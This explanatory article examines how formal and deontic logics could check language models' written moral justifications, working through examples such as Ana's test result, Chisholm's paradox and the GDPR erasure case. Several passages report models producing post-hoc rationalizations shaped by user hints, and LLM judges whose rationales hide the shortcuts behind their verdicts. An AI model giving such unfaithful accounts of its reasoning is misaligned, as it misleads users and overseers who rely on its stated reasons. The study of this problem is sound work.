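# Checking language models' moral reasoning with formal logic

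## What a logic checker can ask of a moral justification

When a user asks a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, whether to report a colleague or pass on bad news, the model usually gives a verdict and a few sentences in support of it. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer. Formal logic offers one way to examine such text. A person or a program translates the sentences into formulas, and a program then checks by fixed rules whether the conclusion follows from the stated reasons and whether those reasons contradict one another. Automatic translation of this kind is called autoformalization. The word comes from mathematics, but Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, surveyed 81 papers and found researchers doing much the same thing in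 planning, logical inference and knowledge representation, often without using the term.

Without a logic checker, someone has to read a language model's moral reasons and judge them, which is difficult because these models write moral prose well. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had 187 people, including a panel of scholars and clergy, compare advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with the columnist's advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Their ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly between the two sources, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice when they had to choose. The advice may simply have been good, but a well-written argument need not reflect a settled view. In 2023, according to *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, ChatGPT argued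 both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. It backed its advice with "well-phrased but not particularly deep arguments", and the advice still influenced people.

Human readers are also slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model, called an LLM judge, do the grading. Fluent text can mislead these judges too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Wu and Aji in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested judges on a set of answers to factual questions, only 23.2% of which were correct. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger judge, became more selective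 when it saw the reasoning. Yet every judge accepted more wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with questions about images. Across 14 judges, the average rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 42.4% to between 28% and 30% when a plausible explanation was attached. Generic filler written to look like an explanation had no such effect, and two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not show the drop. None of the questions were moral, and all had a known right answer. Most moral questions have no answer key, which makes it harder to notice when prose has swayed a judge.

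Proof checking is attractive by comparison because the same formulas under the same rules give the same result, however well or badly the original text was written. When a proof fails, the checker can also identify the step that failed. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, give the case of a patient who refuses a simple life-saving treatment while severely confused by fever. A language model had to explain why one ought to treat the patient. When the proof failed, the failing step showed a gap between the claim that the refusal was not an autonomous decision and the claim that there was an obligation to treat.

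### Validity, truth and the programs that check

In logic, an argument consists of sentences called premises and another called the conclusion. It is valid if the premises entail the conclusion, meaning there is no case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is not. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion. *The scope of logic*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's free textbook, gives this example: oranges are either fruit or musical instruments; oranges are not fruit; therefore oranges are musical instruments. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises, and the second premise is false. Logic can test whether an argument is valid, but somebody has to determine whether its premises are true by other means. In a moral argument, the premises usually include a moral claim, which may be what people disagree about.

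An argument is invalid if it has even one countermodel, which is a case that makes the premises true and the conclusion false (the textbook's term is "counterexample"). Sentences are consistent if at least one case makes all of them true. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions* calls such sentences "jointly possible".

Some good arguments are invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives a standard sort of example: all swans observed so far have been white, Smoothy is a swan, so Smoothy is white. The premises make the conclusion more likely but don't guarantee it. Moral deliberation includes many steps like this, such as predicting how a friend will take bad news. A validity checker will mark every such step as a gap, and a reader then has to decide whether the gap matters.

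A theorem prover is a program that searches for, or checks, a proof that a conclusion follows from premises. Many provers add the denial of the conclusion to the premises and try to derive a contradiction. If they succeed, the premises cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) lists three ways the search can end: the program finds a proof, detects that no proof exists, or runs out of resources. For many logics, no algorithm can guarantee a yes or no in finite time, so failure to find a proof does not by itself show that the argument is invalid.

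An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true, including formulas that involve arithmetic and similar theories. To test an argument, it checks whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If they can't, the argument is valid. If they can, the solver can supply a countermodel, which is a case with true premises and a false conclusion. On hard formulas it may give up, as a theorem prover may. Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are interactive theorem provers. A person or a language model writes the proof, and the program checks every step and can fill in some steps itself.

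### Ana's test result

Suppose a model writes: "Telling Ana her test result would distress her; we should not cause distress; so I ought not to tell her." In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "not" and "if", the argument might look like this, where ∀a means "for every action a" and the arrow means "if … then":

- Distress(tell)
- ∀a(Distress(a) → Forbidden(a))
- Therefore: Forbidden(tell)

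The argument is valid. The second line covers every action, including telling Ana, so it implies Distress(tell) → Forbidden(tell). Together with the first line, this implies Forbidden(tell). A prover that works by contradiction would assume that telling is not forbidden, then derive Forbidden(tell) two steps later.

Without the general rule, the conclusion Forbidden(tell) no longer follows from the premise Distress(tell). A solver can show this with a countermodel containing one action: telling Ana causes distress and is not forbidden. Such cases are common, since doctors regularly cause distress by delivering a bad diagnosis and are not forbidden to do so.

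The countermodel shows that the argument is missing a premise, an unstated assumption without which the conclusion does not follow, but does not identify it. The general rule about distress would make the argument valid. So would "if telling Ana would distress her, then telling her is forbidden", which only restates the argument as a single if-then sentence. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, points out that adding such a restatement makes any argument with a suppressed premise valid, but that banning it outright would not work because some arguments legitimately need such a premise. Making the argument valid therefore shows little. The added premise is more informative because the speaker might not want to accept it. For example, the rule about distress, taken literally, forbids every doctor from delivering bad news.

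Put the rule back, and add three things that many people would also accept: we owe Ana the truth about her result, what we owe is obligatory, and nothing obligatory is forbidden. With ¬ for "not", the premises are now:

1. Distress(tell)
2. ∀a(Distress(a) → Forbidden(a))
3. Owed(tell)
4. ∀a(Owed(a) → Obligatory(a))
5. ∀a(Obligatory(a) → ¬Forbidden(a))

Lines 1 and 2 give Forbidden(tell), as before. Lines 3 and 4 give Obligatory(tell), which with line 5 gives ¬Forbidden(tell). Telling Ana is both forbidden and not forbidden, so the five premises are inconsistent.

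In classical logic, inconsistent premises entail every conclusion. An argument is valid if no case makes its premises all true and its conclusion false, and no case makes inconsistent premises all true. Every argument from those five inconsistent lines is therefore valid, including one that concludes that oranges are musical instruments. A program that tested only for entailment would accept both the original conclusion and its opposite. Farjami and colleagues guard against this "vacuous entailment" by checking the premises for consistency before they attempt a proof.

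The derivation shows that at least one of the five lines must be rejected, but not which one. We could deny that we owe Ana the result, or we could drop line 5 and accept that the same act is sometimes both obligatory and forbidden, which only some logics of obligation allow. Most people would probably reject line 2. Philosophers call a consideration pro tanto if it counts for or against an act without settling the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on which reason is stronger. Read this way, "we should not cause distress" is a defeasible rule, one that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. This removes the contradiction, but the easy proof at the start no longer works either, because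 the conclusion now needs the further premise that nothing outweighs Ana's distress. The model never wrote that premise, which is the one most worth arguing about.

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker whose three verdicts correspond to the three versions of the example. The checker translates a chain of thought one step at a time and uses the SMT solver Z3 to test whether the earlier steps entail each new step, contradict it, or do neither. If the rule about distress is already in place, the earlier steps entail "I ought not to tell her." Without any rule, they neither entail nor contradict it, and the checker then prompts a language model for supporting premises. If the earlier steps are the three about what we owe Ana, they contradict it.

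### Three questions about one paragraph

These checks test the logic of formulas, but the model wrote its argument in English. Whether the formulas mean the same thing as the English sentences is a separate question, called translation faithfulness. For example, "we should not cause distress" can be read as a strict rule or a defeasible one. If the model meant the defeasible rule and the translator wrote the strict one, the translation caused the contradiction about Ana. Distress(tell) also leaves out who is distressed, how badly and for how long. That does no harm as long as the argument doesn't depend on those details.

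Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish the criterion of equivalence, which defines when the formula and the sentence mean the same in the respects that matter for the task, from the validation criterion, a practical test used as a stand-in. In one of their examples from mathematics, the tests were a score for surface similarity to an expert's formula, which does not measure meaning directly, and inspection by hand, which is reliable but laborious. They also note that one text can have several acceptable formalizations and that a system may give different ones on different runs. Proof checking is therefore repeatable only once the formulas are fixed. Feng and colleagues accept the same limit. Their program can prove that the formalized reasoning follows from the premises it inferred, but it cannot guarantee that the original text or those premises are correct.

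Suppose next that the translation is perfect, and that the user's message hinted that she would much rather not have this conversation with Ana. If we remove the hint and ask again, the same model concludes that Ana ought to be told, because we owe her the truth. The first argument still passes every check, since its premises are consistent, its conclusion follows, and its formulas match its sentences. But it lacks causal faithfulness, which requires the written reasons to reflect what drove the model's decision. If the hint settled the answer and the model then wrote the lines about distress to support it, those lines are a post-hoc rationalization.

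Philosophers already distinguish the reasons that justify a person's act from the reasons the person acted on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a government taxes sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax is that it will help reduce child obesity, but the government's own reason may be that some of its members hold shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. In that case, reducing child obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't why the tax exists. The entry also recognises explanatory reasons, which explain an act but need not justify it or be what the agent acted on. This category is the safest for a language model because it doesn't require a position on whether models have motives.

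Even with the hint, the argument about distress may have contributed to the answer. The hint may have turned the model's output towards Ana's feelings, and those considerations may then have produced the answer. In that case the text leaves out part of the cause but is accurate about the rest. Checking the paragraph's logic can't show whether the argument contributed. To find out, researchers have to experiment on the model, by changing what it reads or by intervening in its internal workings. The same problem affects LLM judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that they chose an answer more often when it was labelled "New", and that their written rationales often left out the shortcuts behind their verdicts.

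A bad argument can also be causally faithful. The model may have gone straight from Ana's distress to silence without using a general rule. A checker would report a missing premise, and someone could add the rule about distress to get a valid proof. That would improve the argument but make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

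## How logics of obligation work and where they disagree

In the formulas about Ana, "Obligatory" and "Forbidden" were ordinary predicates. The logic did not connect them, so the list needed line 5, that nothing obligatory is forbidden. Similarly, a student with a duty to submit an assignment is surely permitted to submit it, but Farjami and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow in first-order logic without an added axiom. A deontic logic, which is any logic with operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, includes such steps in its rules. But the many deontic logics differ on which steps are valid, so two checkers based on different ones can give opposite verdicts on the same paragraph without either having a bug.

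### Standard deontic logic

The most cited and most studied system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), is standard deontic logic, or KD for short. It extends propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then", with a single operator O. Op means "it is obligatory that p" or "it ought to be that p", where p is a whole sentence such as "Ana learns her result". Permission and prohibition are abbreviations: Pp ("p is permitted") stands for ¬O¬p, and Fp ("p is forbidden") stands for O¬p. Three principles govern O:

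- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p implies q, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- D: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

D does the work of line 5. Because ¬O¬p is just Pp, it also gives the student her permission.

The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to any given world, some worlds are acceptable, or ideal, meaning that everything obligatory in the given world happens in them. Op is true if p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and Pp is true if p holds in at least one. Axiom D corresponds to the requirement that at least one acceptable world always exists. If Op and O¬p were both true, that world would have to contain both p and ¬p, which is impossible. Op does not imply p, because people can break their obligations,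 so the actual world need not be among the acceptable ones.

Ordinary moral English doesn't always fit this scheme. The encyclopedia's example is "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend", which is sensible advice. If "can" expresses permission, the KD version is P¬a ∧ Oa, where ∧ means "and". But P¬a is equivalent to ¬Oa, so the translation is a contradiction. This happens because KD has one operator for both "must" and "ought", although "must" rules out permission to do otherwise and "ought" often doesn't. Much advice has the form "you don't have to, but you should", and using O for both halves makes all of it inconsistent.

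Risk causes a different problem, which the philosopher John Horty showed with a gambling example. Someone has $5 and may bet it, either winning another $5 or losing what he has. In the best worlds he wins, so he gambles in all of them. If the best worlds are the acceptable ones, it follows that it ought to be that he gambles. Intuitively, though, these facts don't determine whether he should. Similarly, a logic based only on the best outcomes implies that a risky operation ought to go ahead, however likely the patient is to die.

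### Ross's letter

K and necessitation together yield a rule that logicians call inheritance: if p → q is a theorem, then so is Op → Oq. This means that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is obligatory too. To prove the rule, we use necessitation to turn the theorem p → q into O(p → q), then use K to get Op → Oq.

In 1941 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross noticed that this rule has a paradoxical consequence for a simple instruction to mail a letter. Let m be "someone mails the letter" and b "someone burns the letter", with ∨ for "or". Since m → (m ∨ b) is a theorem, O(m) entails O(m ∨ b). A duty to mail the letter therefore entails a duty to mail it or burn it, and a person could apparently meet the second duty by burning it. The same rule produces the Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, whom thieves have robbed. If we write this as O(h ∧ r), with h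 for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "thieves have robbed Smith", inheritance gives O(r), meaning that it ought to be that thieves have robbed Smith.

One defence is that Ross's conclusion only sounds bad. O(m ∨ b) means that every acceptable world contains a mailing or a burning, which is true because they all contain a mailing. Burning the letter may still be forbidden. On this view, the conclusion sounds odd because nobody who knew that the letter must be mailed would say only that it must be mailed or burned. This defence seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the paradox fairly harmless in a program that only tests whether a stated conclusion follows. The paradox would be more of a problem in a program that turned derived formulas back into advice.

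Other logicians reject inheritance, but they then lose inferences that nobody would want to lose, such as the one from "you ought to call her and apologise" to "you ought to apologise". Some philosophers respond to the Samaritan example by arguing that O(h ∧ r) is a bad translation because the duty is conditional: given that thieves have robbed Smith, Jones ought to help him. However, conditional duties are the hardest thing to express in KD.

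### Duties that apply after a wrong

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that apply when someone has failed in another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise; if he is guilty, he should confess. People often ask for moral advice after something has already gone wrong, so a checker of such advice will often have to handle them.

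Chisholm's example has four sentences, here with their most natural translations into KD:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: Og
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t)
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t
4. He does not go: ¬g

A contradiction follows in six steps:

5. O(g → t) → (Og → Ot), by axiom K
6. Og → Ot, from 2 and 5
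7. Ot, from 1 and 6
8. O¬t, from 3 and 4
9. Ot → ¬O¬t, by axiom D
10. ¬O¬t, from 7 and 9

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other, even though the four sentences describe an ordinary situation and a person who wrote them would not be making a mistake.

Line 2 has O outside the conditional, while line 3 has it inside. Moving O outside in line 3 as well would give O(¬g → ¬t), which can't be what the English sentence meant, because it already follows from line 1. The formula g → (¬g → ¬t) is a theorem, so O(¬g → ¬t) follows by inheritance. By the same reasoning, so does O(¬g → t), which would have Jones announce a visit he isn't going to make.

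Suppose instead that O goes inside both conditionals, so that line 2 becomes g → Ot. In propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Since g is false by line 4, that line alone entails g → Ot, and also g → O¬t. Either way the contradiction disappears, but one of the four sentences becomes redundant, even though in English none of them follows from the others.

Giving up axiom D is no better, because lines 7 and 8 remain and Jones would still face a dilemma that the story does not contain. The Internet Encyclopedia's version shows a second difficulty, the "pragmatic oddity". In that version, you ought to keep your promise to help a friend on Friday, you ought to apologise if you don't keep it, and you won't keep it. With or without D, the usual translation entails that you ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. According to the Stanford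 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now accepts that no combination of O and the ordinary arrow can express Chisholm's third sentence.

### When duties really conflict

Jones's dilemma came from the translation into logic, but some dilemmas are real, or at least people report them in good faith. Suppose you have promised one friend that you will be at a meeting and another that you will stay away. You now seem to have two obligations, Op and O¬p. In KD, axiom D makes these contradictory, so together they entail every statement.

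Without D, in the weaker logic K, there is no contradiction, but the result is hardly more useful. For any sentence q:

1. p → (¬p → q) is a theorem of propositional logic
2. Op → O(¬p → q), from 1 by inheritance
3. O(¬p → q), from 2 and Op
4. O¬p → Oq, from 3 by axiom K
5. Oq, from 4 and O¬p

Since q was arbitrary, everything is obligatory, and since q could have been a negation, everything is also forbidden. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In terms of worlds, K allows a situation with no acceptable worlds, and every sentence is then vacuously true in all of them.

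A model might write about Ana, "I owe her the truth, I also owe it to her not to cause her this distress, and I can't do both." This may be the most honest thing anyone could write about her case, but a KD checker will report it as inconsistent, just as it would a text that carelessly asserted a duty and later denied it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) separates the two cases. Op with O¬p is consistent in a logic that accommodates conflicts, whereas Op with ¬Op is not. Philosophers dispute whether genuine moral dilemmas exist. KD rules them out, but a user can't tell that from the word "inconsistent" alone.

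Most conflicts between duties are less direct than a conflict between p and ¬p. In one standard case, you have agreed to meet someone for lunch and your child starts choking. Going to lunch and rushing the child to hospital are logically compatible, but the circumstances make it impossible to do both. KD can represent both duties, Op and Oq, without contradiction as long as it contains no notion of what is possible. A contradiction arises if we add ◇, for "it is possible that", and the principle that ought implies can, Op → ◇p. In KD, the two duties combine into O(p ∧ q), a step called aggregation. Ought-implies-can then gives ◇(p ∧ q), which contradicts the fact that you cannot do both.

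Logics that tolerate conflict have to block the explosion. Some drop aggregation, so that two incompatible duties never combine into one impossible duty. Others restrict inheritance. A third group, the paraconsistent logics, gives up the classical principle that a contradiction entails everything. All of them lose inferences that have nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose you have the two conflicting promises about the meeting, and you also ought to visit Tom and, if you visit him, to give him a letter. Giving Tom the letter is compatible with either promise, but in each of the three kinds of logic the duty to do so no longer follows. A checker built on one of them would accept a report of a dilemma but would mark many unrelated steps in the argument as unsupported.

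More recent systems try to limit the damage. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* (Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte) presents an "adaptive" logic that applies aggregation as far as the premises allow. When the stated duties are consistent, it gives the same results as KD. *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) does something similar for inheritance. Both improve on earlier systems by the logician Lou Goble, which came close to the strength of KD only if the user supplied extra premises. Checking a language model's text that way would mean adding yet more premises that the model never wrote.

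### Ranking worlds from best to worst

KD only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, so it gives no guidance on how to behave when no acceptable world can be reached. The most popular remedy is to rank the worlds. In 1969 Bengt Hansson introduced a two-place operator O(q/p), read as "given p, it is obligatory that q", which is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. An unconditional duty Oq is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall. Logics with such a two-place operator are called dyadic deontic logics. They include Lennart Åqvist's system E, which several theorem provers can now run.

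In Jones's case, we can rank the worlds where he goes and tells his neighbours highest, then the worlds where he stays at home and doesn't tell them, and then the worlds where he does one without the other. Og, O(t/g) and O(¬t/¬g) are then all true, and the actual world can be one where he stays at home. The four sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others.

The ranking doesn't provide advice for Jones's actual situation, because it doesn't validate factual detachment, the inference from p and O(q/p) to Oq. Jones isn't going, and given that he isn't going, he ought not to say he is. It doesn't follow that he ought not to say so, because he still tells his neighbours he is coming in the best worlds overall. The ranking does validate deontic detachment, the inference from Op and O(q/p) to Oq. This yields Ot, which means that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, even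 though he isn't. Defenders reply that failing in one duty doesn't release him from the duties that depended on it.

A logic can't accept both kinds of detachment without restriction, since together they bring back the contradiction. Factual detachment isn't clearly the better choice, either. In James Forrester's 1984 example, a man is going to kill his mother, and if he kills her, he ought to kill her gently. Unrestricted factual detachment then makes it his duty to kill her gently, and inheritance makes it his duty to kill her. Many dyadic logicians compromise by allowing factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nothing anyone does can now change it. This works well enough for past wrongs, but a checker then needs information about what is settled, which a paragraph of moral reasoning rarely includes.

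Dyadic logics also have smaller drawbacks. O(p/p) is an axiom of system E, because the best worlds where p holds are worlds where p holds. It follows that, given that you steal, it is obligatory that you steal. A duty under one condition may also lapse under a more specific one. If you borrowed a neighbour's car, you ought to return the keys tonight, but if he is drunk and wants to drive, you ought not to. Straßer (2010), in *An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas*, calls the treatment of inferences from a general condition to a more specific one a central problem for dyadic logics, because in most cases we want the duty to carry over. System E alone doesn't carry it over, even when the added detail is irrelevant, such as rain or the day of the week.

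A stronger assumption is that the ranking is transitive, so that if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. The duty then still holds after adding any detail that is true in some of the best worlds meeting the original condition. It rains in some of those worlds, so the duty still holds in the rain, but the neighbour is presumably drunk in none of them, so the duty isn't guaranteed to hold when that detail is added.

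The structure of the ranking also determines whether duties can conflict. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, proved that KD corresponds to rankings that are reflexive, transitive and connected, where "connected" means that of any two worlds, one is at least as good as the other. Allowing any ranking gives a weaker logic, P, which allows conflicting duties. The dispute over dilemmas is therefore related to another dispute in ethics, about whether all outcomes are comparable.

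### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones (2002) wanted a logic in which the promise-breaker ought to apologise. They kept conditional obligations and derived two kinds of unconditional obligation from them. Ideal obligations depend on what would be fixed whatever the people involved decided, while actual obligations depend on what is fixed given what they have decided. If you have decided not to help your friend on Friday, though you still could, your ideal obligation is to keep the promise and not apologise, but your actual obligation is to apologise. The two kinds of obligation use different operators, so there is no contradiction, and the pragmatic oddity doesn't arise either.

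The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. The first is that "ought" doesn't seem to be ambiguous in this way, because the duty to keep the promise and the duty to apologise look like the same sort of duty, in force at different times. The second, more serious objection is that if the actual obligations are the ones meant to guide action, it is too easy to get rid of an obligation, because deciding to break a promise changes what you ought to do even while you could still keep it. A checker using this logic could accept the argument "I've decided not to go, so what I ought to do now is write a nice apology", even though a friend would reply that you should go.

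Anyone translating text into logic must also decide whether an "ought" expresses an ideal or an actual obligation. English has no separate words for the two, and a translator who guesses wrong may create a contradiction or hide one.

### Rules with exceptions

The logics so far treat a moral principle as holding in every case it covers. Defeasible deontic logics instead use rules that other rules can defeat. In the usual example, you have a lunch appointment, but your child is choking. The rule to keep appointments and the rule to rescue your child both apply, but the second is stronger. In a typical system, a duty stands if some applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is weaker. You therefore ought to go to the hospital, and the duty to be at lunch is defeated without contradiction.

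These logics are non-monotonic, meaning that adding a premise can remove a conclusion. In classical logic, a valid argument stays valid no matter what premises you add. In a non-monotonic logic, "you have an appointment, so you ought to go" is acceptable until someone mentions the child. This is closer to how people argue, but it changes what a successful check means. The earlier treatment of Ana's case needed an explicit premise that nothing outweighs her distress. A defeasible logic assumes this premise unless the text mentions a stronger consideration, so a model could get a one-sided argument past the checker by leaving out the other side.

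A proof also assumes a ranking of the rules, and nearly all of the moral disagreement is about that ranking. We can correctly derive that we ought to tell Ana if honesty ranks above avoiding distress, and that we ought not to if the ranking is reversed. If neither rule has priority, a cautious system yields no conclusion and a permissive one allows either.

Exceptions are also a poor model of wrongdoing. The philosopher Daniel Bonevac (1998) applied a defeasible "if … then" to contrary-to-duty cases, with facts taking precedence over ideals. In his system, it follows that the promise-breaker ought to apologise, and never that he ought not to. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this blurs the difference between a duty being defeated and being violated. If you miss lunch to save your child, a stronger duty defeats the appointment, but if you miss it because you couldn't be bothered, you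 violate a duty that still has its full strength. Whether you behaved badly depends on that difference, so a logic for moral justifications ought to preserve it.

Another family of systems, the norm-based logics, starts from a list of explicit rules instead of possible worlds. In input/output logic, the best developed of these, a rule is a pair (a, b), read as "if a, then b ought to be". The logic takes facts as input and outputs the obligations that the rules attach to them. Part of the motivation is a puzzle that the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised. If moral sentences are neither true nor false, validity can't mean preserving truth, so it is unclear how one "ought" could follow from another. Input/output logic doesn't need its rules to have truth values. But it has difficulty with a kind of sentence that is common in moral prose, where an obligation is part of a larger statement,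 such as "people believe that murder is wrong, and some commit it anyway".

### From "is" to "ought"

All these logics have to deal with arguments that offer only facts in support of a duty. David Hume complained around 1740 that moral writers slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. In KD, the step is provably invalid. Facts stated without O describe the actual world but don't limit which worlds are acceptable from it. So if the facts are consistent and q isn't a logical truth, there is a model in which the facts hold but q is false in some acceptable world. Oq is false in that model, so the facts don't entail it.

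A checker will therefore report a missing premise whenever a text supports a duty with facts alone, as with Ana's distress, however many facts it gives. The argument also needs a bridging premise that connects the facts to the duty. A premise about value may not be enough. In Farjami and colleagues' case of the feverish patient, one premise is that promoting others' wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him. "Good" is not an obligation operator, so the argument still needs premises that lead from what is good to a reason for treatment, and from that reason to an obligation. Most readers supply such links without noticing. Their absence from the text is not evidence that they are false or that the writer was hiding them.

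In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior argued that there is no general gap between "is" and "ought", because moral conclusions can follow from non-moral premises. His example used a factual sentence F, "Tea-drinking is common in England", and a moral sentence M, "All New Zealanders ought to be shot". F entails F ∨ M ("F or M"). If F ∨ M is a moral sentence, then a purely factual sentence entails a moral one. If it isn't, then F ∨ M and ¬F ("not F") are both non-moral, and together they entail M.

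Prior's argument is valid, and it refutes the claim that no sentence containing "ought" ever follows from facts. Chisholm's example also refutes it, since "Jones does not go" entails g → Ot. But the proof about KD still holds, because it concerned conclusions of the form Oq, a plain statement of duty, and F ∨ Oq does not have that form. When F ∨ Oq is used as a premise instead, it is a bridging premise, because it is equivalent to ¬F → Oq, meaning that if F is false, q is obligatory.

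Another of Prior's examples is that undertakers are church officers, so undertakers ought to do whatever all church officers ought to do. Charles Pigden replied in 1989 that the moral word in these conclusions plays no part in making the arguments valid. The argument about undertakers is still valid if you replace "ought to" with "refuse to" throughout. An argument that Ana's doctor ought to keep silent doesn't stay valid under that sort of replacement, so it needs its bridge.

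Some logics have built-in bridge principles, which link facts to obligations. If a system includes ought-implies-can, "it is impossible to reach Ana today" entails that there is no duty to reach her today, with no further premise. System E has an axiom under which whatever is settled as true is also obligatory. This is usually harmless, because nobody can violate a duty to bring about the inevitable, but it makes the argument "this can't be changed, so it ought to be" valid.

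### One text in four logics

A short text about data protection brings these differences together. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, took two rules from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and added a duty from a customer agreement and a fact. In slightly simplified form:

- We must process personal data lawfully.
- If we have processed data unlawfully, we must erase it.
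- It is obligatory to keep the data if we process it lawfully.
- We have processed some data unlawfully.

With l for lawful processing and e for erasure, the KD version is Ol, ¬l → Oe, O(l → ¬e) and ¬l, which has the same structure as Chisholm's example. The first and third formulas give O¬e, the second and fourth give Oe, and axiom D makes the set inconsistent. In a 2019 paper, Benzmüller and colleagues ran a version of this example in the proof assistant Isabelle. The program proved a contradiction within a few milliseconds, and it also proved an obligation to kill Mary, a person the text never connects with the data.

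The text is consistent in a dyadic logic, as shown by a ranking that puts lawful processing without erasure first, unlawful processing with erasure second, and everything else below. But the duty to erase remains conditional on unlawful processing, and the unconditional duty is still not to erase. Carmo and Jones's logic also avoids contradiction, and Benzmüller and colleagues report that the duty to erase follows in it. That duty follows in input/output logic too, but the simplest version also outputs the original duty, so the company ought to process the data lawfully and erase it, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

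| Logic | Is the text consistent? | Must the company erase the data? |
|---|---|---|
| KD | No | Yes, and every other obligation follows as well |
| Dyadic logic with ranked worlds | Yes | Only "given unlawful processing"; the unconditional duty is not to erase |
| Carmo and Jones | Yes | Yes |
| Input/output logic (simplest version) | Yes | Yes, alongside the duty to process it lawfully |

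## Ethical theories formalised by human experts

A checker needs software that can reason in the chosen logic, but few theorem provers handle deontic logics directly. Writing a new prover for each logic is slow and needs expertise. Benzmüller and colleagues propose LogiKEy, a method that defines the deontic logic inside a more expressive classical logic, so that existing provers can be used without modification.

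### A deontic logic inside higher-order logic

The host logic is higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as individual things. A deontic sentence becomes a property of possible worlds. For example, "Ana learns her result" becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. Each deontic operator is then defined as a function of such properties, in a way that matches the operator's meaning.

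Take the conditional obligation O(q/p) from Åqvist's system E. With R(w, v) for "world w is at least as good as world v", the definition is:

- O(q/p) = ∀w ((p(w) ∧ ∀v (p(v) → R(w, v))) → q(w))

The part before the last arrow picks out the best p-worlds, which are the worlds where p holds that are at least as good as every world where p holds. The formula requires q to hold in each of them. All of system E takes about 30 lines in Isabelle/HOL, the higher-order version of the proof assistant Isabelle. Users write ordinary deontic formulas, and Isabelle unfolds the definitions in the background.

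Isabelle searches for proofs mainly with Sledgehammer, which passes a problem to a group of automatic provers and SMT solvers, and for models and countermodels mainly with Nitpick. For example, Isabelle proved from the definition that if the ranking of worlds is transitive, a duty still holds after adding any detail that is true in some of the best worlds. Nitpick showed that the converse is false by finding a non-transitive ranking in which duties also persist in this way. For the data-protection rules in system E, Nitpick found a model of the whole set and a countermodel to the claim that the rules imply a duty to kill Mary. Nitpick searches only finite models, so it could not help with a logic of action and time that a student encoded, which requires infinite ones.

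Benzmüller and colleagues also cite a pen-and-paper proof that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. They call this "faithfulness", but it relates two formal languages and doesn't show whether a formula matches an English sentence. LogiKEy relies on people to ensure that match. Ideally, a team of logicians, ethicists or lawyers, and practitioners decides which concepts to represent and how abstractly, encodes the theory, and examines what follows from it. If the results are unexpected, the team revises the theory or even the underlying logic. Vague terms stay vague until someone chooses a more precise reading, though the tools make it quick to try several.

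### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

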